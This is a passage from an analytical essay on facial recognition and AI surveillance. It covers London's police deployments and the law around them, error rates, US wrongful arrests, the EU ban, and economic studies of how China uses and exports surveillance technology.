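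The claimants argued that the limits still left police free to use the cameras across much of London. The policy's definition of a hotspot, which Garbett quotes, gives this argument some support. A hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police district. About a quarter of a district could therefore qualify on its crime rate alone, and other places could qualify because crime was rising. But the legal question was whether clear rules limit the power, and a broad power can pass that test. The judges refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covers because they thought the reports irrelevant to that question.

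The court did not decide whether the policy was disproportionate or breached equality law, because the claimants did not argue either point. Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, told Ball that the court's approach was "defensible" but left campaigners with nowhere to take their broader concerns.

### How often the cameras are wrong

The Met used live facial recognition 23 times in 2023 and 231 times in 2025, by Garbett's count. The software comes from NEC, a Japanese company that also supplied King's Cross, and the cameras come from Axis, a Swedish company. The software now makes far fewer mistakes than it did in the trials. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on the technology for the Met and nationally, says in Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) that the cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the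 year to September 2025 and produced ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest.

Garbett's report notes that in 2025 the Met arrested 1,130 people because of the technology and stopped another 925 without taking further action. These numbers are compatible with Chiswick's, because a correct match is often not a reason for an arrest. The watchlists include people under court orders, such as sex offenders, and officers may only check that they are obeying the conditions. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. The technology probably identified most of the 925 correctly, although the police still interrupted their day.

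Ten false alerts among 3 million faces is one for every 300,000 passers-by. The rate has to be this low because wanted people are rare in a crowd, so even a small error rate among everyone else can produce more false alerts than correct ones. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent passer-by in a thousand, it would produce 3,000 false alerts among 3 million people. The Met's arrests and other stops suggest only about 2,000 correct matches a year, so roughly three alerts in five would be wrong.

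The real error rate is about 300 times lower, but the same problem arises wherever wanted people are rarer. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that fixed cameras on lampposts in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in a six-month pilot, during which more than 470,000 people passed them. London's rail police scanned slightly more faces, over 500,000, in a trial that cost £320,000. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that the trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. If cameras eventually scanned 3 million faces a day, the Met's current error rate would mean about 3,650 false alerts a year.

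This arithmetic wrongly treats errors as random. A man who looks like his wanted brother may set off the alarm every time he passes a camera. Error rates can also differ by race. *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*, a 2025 investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reported that officers had previously used a match threshold at which the software was more likely to misidentify black people. The Met now uses a setting at which tests found no statistically significant bias, though no law requires it to.

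### The case for the cameras

Supporters of the technology can point to some striking arrests. In 2025 a camera picked out David Cheneler, a registered sex offender who had served nine years for 21 offences against children. He was alone with a six-year-old girl and went back to prison for two years. The Croydon cameras found a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years. The Met says the technology helped officers arrest about 2,500 wanted people between the start of 2024 and May 2026. Chiswick argues that a force with less money and fewer officers has to work differently, and officers cannot scan a crowd for thousands of people at once by eye.

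It is less clear how much the cameras reduce crime. The Home Office announcement *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a 10.5 per cent fall in crime in the Croydon area during the pilot, compared with the previous year. This would be more persuasive with figures for similar places that had no cameras. It is also hard to say whether the same money would have achieved more elsewhere, because the mayor's office and the Met did not provide figures when Garbett asked what the deployments cost and how many officers they needed.

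The public seems to be broadly in favour. Chiswick told Reuters that 80 per cent of people in the Met's quarterly surveys support its use of the technology. In 2025 she described a similar result as support for "innovative technology, including facial recognition cameras", which is vaguer. Even if support for facial recognition alone is somewhat lower, it would be wrong to say that London's police have imposed the cameras on a hostile public.

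Critics mostly object to live facial recognition in principle. Big Brother Watch, the civil liberties group whose director brought the High Court case with Thompson, says the cameras treat everyone as a suspect and fears that people will stay away from protests. In May 2026 the Met used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, on the approaches to an anti-immigration march in central London. The force said it had intelligence about a possible threat from someone attending, and that it had kept the cameras off the march route. Such intelligence is a reasonable justification for a single search, but people on their way to a march cannot tell whom the police are looking for.

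### Britain's planned law

On 4 November 2026 the British government said it would legislate on facial recognition. Police could use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules, and shops and other businesses would have their own code. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies* (2026), its response to a public consultation, the Home Office also promises that the law will set out specific powers and duties for the bodies that use the technology.

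This would answer the complaint that Parliament has never decided the matter, but the test of whether wanted people "could be present" is weak, because in central London they nearly always could be. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

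The Metropolitan Police plans to install fixed facial recognition cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026, and the government is paying to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales. The government is also considering using live facial recognition at transport hubs and public events to enforce immigration law, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026).

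### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

The EU started from the opposite position. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. Garbett's report lists these as targeted searches for victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, the prevention of a specific terrorist threat, and the search for suspects in serious crimes such as murder, rape and armed robbery. The Act's exceptions also cover missing people and imminent threats to life. The report dates the ban to a European Parliament vote in June 2023, but the Parliament voted then for a ban without these exceptions. National governments won them in negotiations later that year.

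The ban has applied since February 2025. A member state that wants to use the exceptions must pass its own law, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in emergencies. The Met's practice would be hard to fit into these rules because its watchlist of about 17,000 people includes some who are only under court orders, and a police superintendent can authorise a deployment.

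The ban covers only real-time scanning. Police may still use facial recognition on recorded footage, under separate rules. The Act also forbids AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, a practice that matters a great deal in the United States.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The American cases in *Code Dependent* mostly involve detectives searching a database for a suspect's face, not live cameras. In the excerpt in The Walrus, Murgia describes Nijer Parks, a Black man from New Jersey who spent ten days in jail in 2019 after software wrongly linked him to shoplifting and an assault on a police officer. The case collapsed a year later for lack of evidence. Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in his front garden, in front of his family, for shoplifting he had not committed. Facial recognition put the American student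 Amara Majeed in danger by wrongly identifying her as one of the 2019 Easter bombers in Sri Lanka, where her relatives saw her face on the evening news.

Vagle describes a later case of this kind in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, an essay in the Stanford Law Review. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Facial recognition software had searched billions of photographs from the internet for a likely match. Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. After the case became public in March 2026, the West Fargo police admitted "a few errors" and changed their AI policies, but they did not apologise to her.

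Murgia connects the arrests with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru 2018), which found error rates below 1 per cent for light-skinned men and around 35 per cent for darker-skinned women in products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++. The book wrongly attributes the study to three Microsoft researchers, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji. Raji is not an author, and the study's title page lists Buolamwini at the MIT Media Lab and only Gebru at Microsoft.

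The book also calls the products face recognition systems, but the study tested whether they could tell men from women, not whether they could recognise a particular person. The 35 per cent therefore does not mean that police software misidentified a third of Black women. The study is still relevant because it found a likely source of bias in the data. Buolamwini and Gebru report that almost 80 per cent of the people in IJB-A, the first of the US government face datasets that Murgia investigated, had lighter skin.

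Identification has become much more accurate since then, both in tests on mugshots and on the streets of London. But an overall average can still hide differences between groups, and better software did not prevent what happened to Lipps.

Her case fits Ricanek's view that the fault lies with "the humans" and not the algorithms, since an ordinary check of her whereabouts would have cleared her. Vagle similarly argues that people defer to a computer's answer, and that police can then use it to avoid responsibility. Murgia told the magazine The Week that the people in her stories were often hurt by "human failures in how we implement" AI, such as trusting it too much and having no backup when it goes wrong.

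This understates the software's role. A search of billions of faces is very good at finding strangers who look like the suspect. When the detective compares the pictures, the real likeness feels like confirmation, although the search was bound to produce a similar face. The detective is at fault for not checking further, but the software made the mistake much easier to make. It also matters how easily a misidentified person can correct the mistake. Thompson could show the officers a photograph of a passport and go home, whereas Lipps had to persuade a court in another state.

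### Hyderabad

*Code Dependent* looks at people in India who have little chance of challenging the cameras. According to The Week, Murgia writes about religious minorities and Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, living under facial recognition surveillance in the slums of Hyderabad. Elsewhere in the book, she names India, Uganda and Hong Kong as places where facial recognition has helped to stifle political opposition and protest. This is a serious charge against an electoral democracy, and the passage cites no specific incident to support it.

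The Hyderabad case also makes it harder to argue that a democratic public can consent on everyone's behalf, because a majority may be happy with cameras that mostly watch other people. Garbett makes a similar complaint about London, where the Met tends to use live facial recognition in areas with more Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity residents than the city's average. The Met can reply that it goes where the crime is, but a citywide survey does not show how people feel in the areas where it uses the cameras.

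## Does AI strengthen authoritarian states?

In most of the places Murgia visited for *Code Dependent*, AI benefited people who were already well off and harmed people who were not. She told Intelligence Squared that this pattern entrenches power. Her 2024 interviews contain the steps of an argument, though she does not set it out formally.

Murgia counts fewer than half a dozen companies with the data, infrastructure and expertise needed to build an AI system. People assessed by AI are in the weakest position, because they usually cannot see how the system works. Diana did not know why her two sons were on Amsterdam's list of likely offenders. Murgia told Hendrix that nobody can fully explain how a deep learning system gets from its data to its answer, and that its mistakes multiply when no human is there to catch them.

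Murgia says China differs from Western countries because its government holds data connected across the country and can build its own technology. She does not quite say that such a state gains the most from AI, but her argument implies it, because a government with connected records, its own tools and no duty to explain itself has every advantage she describes.

Xinjiang does not fit this argument neatly. The known rules of the IJOP were crude, and the main reason residents could not understand them was that the police kept them secret. The region's police also relied on American software during the mass detentions.

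Murgia separately describes companies as "quasi-states". A Mexican political scientist told her that Mexico's government had depended on Google for data collection during the pandemic. Murgia also points to the contract that Palantir, an American data company, won with Britain's health service. This is also a claim about concentrated power, but it suggests that AI makes many states weaker, because a government that cannot track an epidemic without Google has lost some of its power to a company.

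### Protests and police purchases in China

The best evidence that facial recognition helps an authoritarian government comes from *AI-tocracy*, a study by four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It examines whether Chinese officials buy the technology in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest.

The economists took 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as boycott threats. They then searched nearly 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The economists compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, from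 one quarter of the year to the next.

Unrest led the police to buy more facial recognition software. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

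However, places with more unrest may also differ from quieter ones in other ways. A boomtown, for example, could have both more protests and a richer police force. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but has little to do with police budgets. They used an algorithm to choose the most useful predictors from 18 weather measures, such as thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest caused partly by the weather also led to purchases, with a larger estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

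It is harder to tell whether the technology reduces protests, because the police buy most of it where there is most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that normally brings people out to protest, and found that it brought out fewer where the police already had a lot of facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought cameras, the reduction was more than half, although cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference either, so the result probably does not just reflect modern, well-run local governments.

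This design is clever, but the result is less solid than the first. The basic estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. It reaches the usual 5 per cent level when the economists allow for population. The purchases, unlike the weather, are also not random. The estimate for software and cameras together is hard to interpret too, because in average weather unrest was higher where the police had accumulated more of both.

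Reports of unrest could also fall because censorship increased, even if unrest did not. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

The study also contains little about the camps. It mostly covers ordinary Chinese cities, and its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of the security contracts in Xinjiang. The economists do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

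Beraja and colleagues also found that a company that won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. About five of these were for commercial customers. The researchers suggest that one reason for the increase is access to government data, such as video from street cameras, which companies can use to train their software. They infer the political motive for these contracts from the timing, because no contract states it. If they are right, Murgia's point about China building its own technology is incomplete, because repression also helps to fund that technology.

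### Selling surveillance abroad

The same companies became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large increase because very few export at all. In a follow-up paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of these deals and the United States made 215.

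Chinese and American companies differed more in who their customers were. Among the world's 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones. The average mature democracy made 1.6 deals with Chinese companies and 2.4 with American ones. Mature democracies are richer and buy more technology of all kinds, so the economists also compared these deals with trade in products such as robots. Relative to its other high-tech exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American companies showed no such pattern. Refusals to sell do not seem to explain this, since only three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced a ban, and the Chinese pattern predated the first ban in 2018.

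Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the likelihood by about 7 to 10 percentage points. The economists also found the effect for Chinese weapons, but not in mature democracies or for purchases from the United States. This is fairly good evidence that some governments buy the technology to control their own people.

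There is much less evidence that AI keeps authoritarian governments in power. Elections became less free and fair in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the purchases caused this. A government determined to hold on to power may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Buying American systems during unrest was associated with a decline of about the same size, although that estimate is less precise. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. Only six countries made this transition, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

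In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) worry most about countries between democracy and dictatorship. China spent decades building its system on top of neighbourhood committees and local party officials. A government without any of this can now buy a ready-made package of cameras and software. Once it has linked the cameras to a national identity database, a later government will find them hard to remove. Carrozza and colleagues name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the countries interested in such packages.

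The risk is real, but a country that buys only facial recognition cameras may get a less effective system than Xinjiang's, which relied heavily on officials' home visits. The country would still need people to act on the cameras' alerts.

### Technical standards

Surveillance practices can also spread less directly, through technical standards. In December 2019 the FT reported, citing leaked documents, that Chinese companies were proposing standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telecoms standards. According to The Star's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards, say leaked documents* (2019), the companies included ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, and the proposals also covered video monitoring and city and vehicle surveillance.

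Segal (2019) explains in *Cyber Week in Review* that Europe and North America have their own standards bodies, so companies from elsewhere have more influence at the ITU, and that the Chinese companies hoped to open up markets in the developing world. A company that helps to write a standard can make sure its own products meet it. LiCAS News reported complaints from human rights lawyers that the drafts read more like policy recommendations than technical specifications. A standard that requires cameras to store certain data settles a privacy question that a parliament might have wanted to debate.

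In March 2020, Murgia and Gross reported in *Inside China's controversial mission to reinvent the internet* on "New IP", a proposal by Huawei and its partners to replace the protocol that governs how data travels across the internet. Engadget's *China, Huawei propose internet protocol with a built-in killswitch* (2020) describes a "shut up command", with which the centre of the network could stop any given address from sending or receiving data.

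Internet Governance Project's *About That Chinese Reinvention of the Internet* (2020) calls the FT article's claims "distorted and inaccurate" and mocks the idea that China was about to impose a new internet on the world through the ITU. The China Story's *Will China reinvent the Internet?* adds that a focus on Chinese political motives hides the other interests involved. The critics have a point that the danger was overstated, because a proposal at the ITU does not force anyone to rebuild a network, and China already censors the existing internet very effectively. The FT's reporting is good evidence of what Chinese companies wanted, but much weaker evidence that any government changed how it watches its people as a result.

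### The threshold problem

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that AI can find opponents before they act, which is what autocrats most want from it. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives everyone a risk score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a threat, which is a separate decision from setting the match threshold in facial recognition. If the risk cut-off is low, the police punish loyal people, and if it is high, they miss real opponents.

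In an imaginary city of a million people, 100 are planning a protest. With a low cut-off, the system flags 90 of them, along with 1 per cent of everybody else, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged is an organiser. If the police raise the cut-off until the system flags only one in 10,000 of the others, they bother only about 100 innocent people, but the system might find only 40 of the organisers. The other 60 carry on, and the police may think that the city is calm.

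A better system could change this arithmetic by finding 90 organisers and flagging only 100 other people, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they argue that no amount of processing power can change it. They are more convincing on why such a system may never exist. People leave their phones at home or switch to coded language once they learn what the police are looking for. Local officials hide or exaggerate incidents depending on whether their superiors want stability or vigilance, so the system learns from bad data.

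A defender of Murgia's argument could also reply that an authoritarian government can tolerate the errors. Even with the low cut-off, the police have narrowed a million people down to about 10,000 and raised the chance that any one suspect is an organiser from one in 10,000 to about one in 110. Officers can then question all of them, much as the authorities did in Xinjiang. False alarms may even help the government, since people who cannot tell what will get them flagged have a reason to keep quiet about everything. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that this fear is powerful, but they expect it to fade as people see the system fail.

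Their main example is China's covid health codes, which labelled people green, yellow or red and could confine them to their homes. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of some bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, protests against lockdowns spread to several cities, and on 7 December the government dropped many of its restrictions.

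This example only partly supports their case. The Henan officials knew whom they wanted to stop, and the codes let them do it remotely, so the problem was not a badly set threshold. The crowds in November were protesting mainly against lockdowns and only partly against software errors. But the protests show that surveillance on this scale could not prevent a national movement. The authorities detained some protesters afterwards.

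Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI is good at recognising people the police already have on file. In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had demonstrated alone. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court. Catching a lone protester is much easier than predicting who will become one, and it may be enough for many governments.

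After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed cameras to catch women without a headscarf. The cameras did not prevent millions of people from demonstrating in all 31 provinces in January 2026. Security forces and foreign militias stopped the demonstrations with live ammunition and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

### Rising dissent in China

The China Dissent Monitor, which Carrozza and colleagues cite, has recorded more dissent in China as surveillance has spread. People still protest about unpaid wages, land seizures, pollution and corrupt local officials, and they can organise by word of mouth.

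This counts heavily against the view that AI has given the Communist Party total control. It counts less against the claim that surveillance reduces protest, because there might have been even more protests without the cameras, as Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge. The AI-tocracy study tries to measure the difference the cameras make, and its result is compatible with a rising total number of protests. A count of incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. The party may not much mind many separate wage disputes, as long as workers in different towns do not join together.

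The 2022 protests are harder to dismiss because they did join up, and some of the protesters criticised the national leadership directly. They also came after the period Beraja and colleagues studied. Surveillance could prevent many small protests and still fail to prevent larger ones over a grievance that most of the country shares.

Carrozza and colleagues go further and suggest that surveillance may cause some of the unrest by eroding trust in the government. They cite research finding that people with less trust in the government protest more. That does not show that cameras cause the distrust, and bad local government could explain both the distrust and the protests.

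### Murgia on resistance and extinction

Murgia does not think that AI is unstoppable, and she often blames the people who use it as much as the software. *Code Dependent* ends with ten questions to ask about any AI system, including who oversees its decisions and whether people can appeal to a human being. These questions are useful in a hospital or a welfare office, but less so in Xinjiang, where whoever heard the appeal would probably work for the same authorities. When a government uses AI to lock up people it distrusts, its officials are using the system as they intended.

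She is also hopeful about resistance, and told Intelligence Squared that people "can have a voice" in how automated systems treat them. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention protesters in Hong Kong who used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, though the deaths in Iran show what a government can do when surveillance fails. Anastasopoulos and Lian also recommend publicising surveillance systems' mistakes, so that people stop thinking the systems are all-seeing. This is a good argument for work like Maya Wang's. It is also a reason for journalists not to exaggerate what an authoritarian government's cameras can do, because doing so helps that government.

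Murgia complained to Hendrix in June 2024 that people in technology seem more comfortable discussing a far future in which AI "might wipe out humanity" than asking whom it is harming today. She may be right about some of them, but she offered no evidence that concern about extinction takes attention away from present harms, and people can worry about both. The two concerns also overlap. If AI could one day make an authoritarian government impossible to remove, what Murgia describes in Xinjiang is both a present harm and an early sign of a much longer-lasting one.
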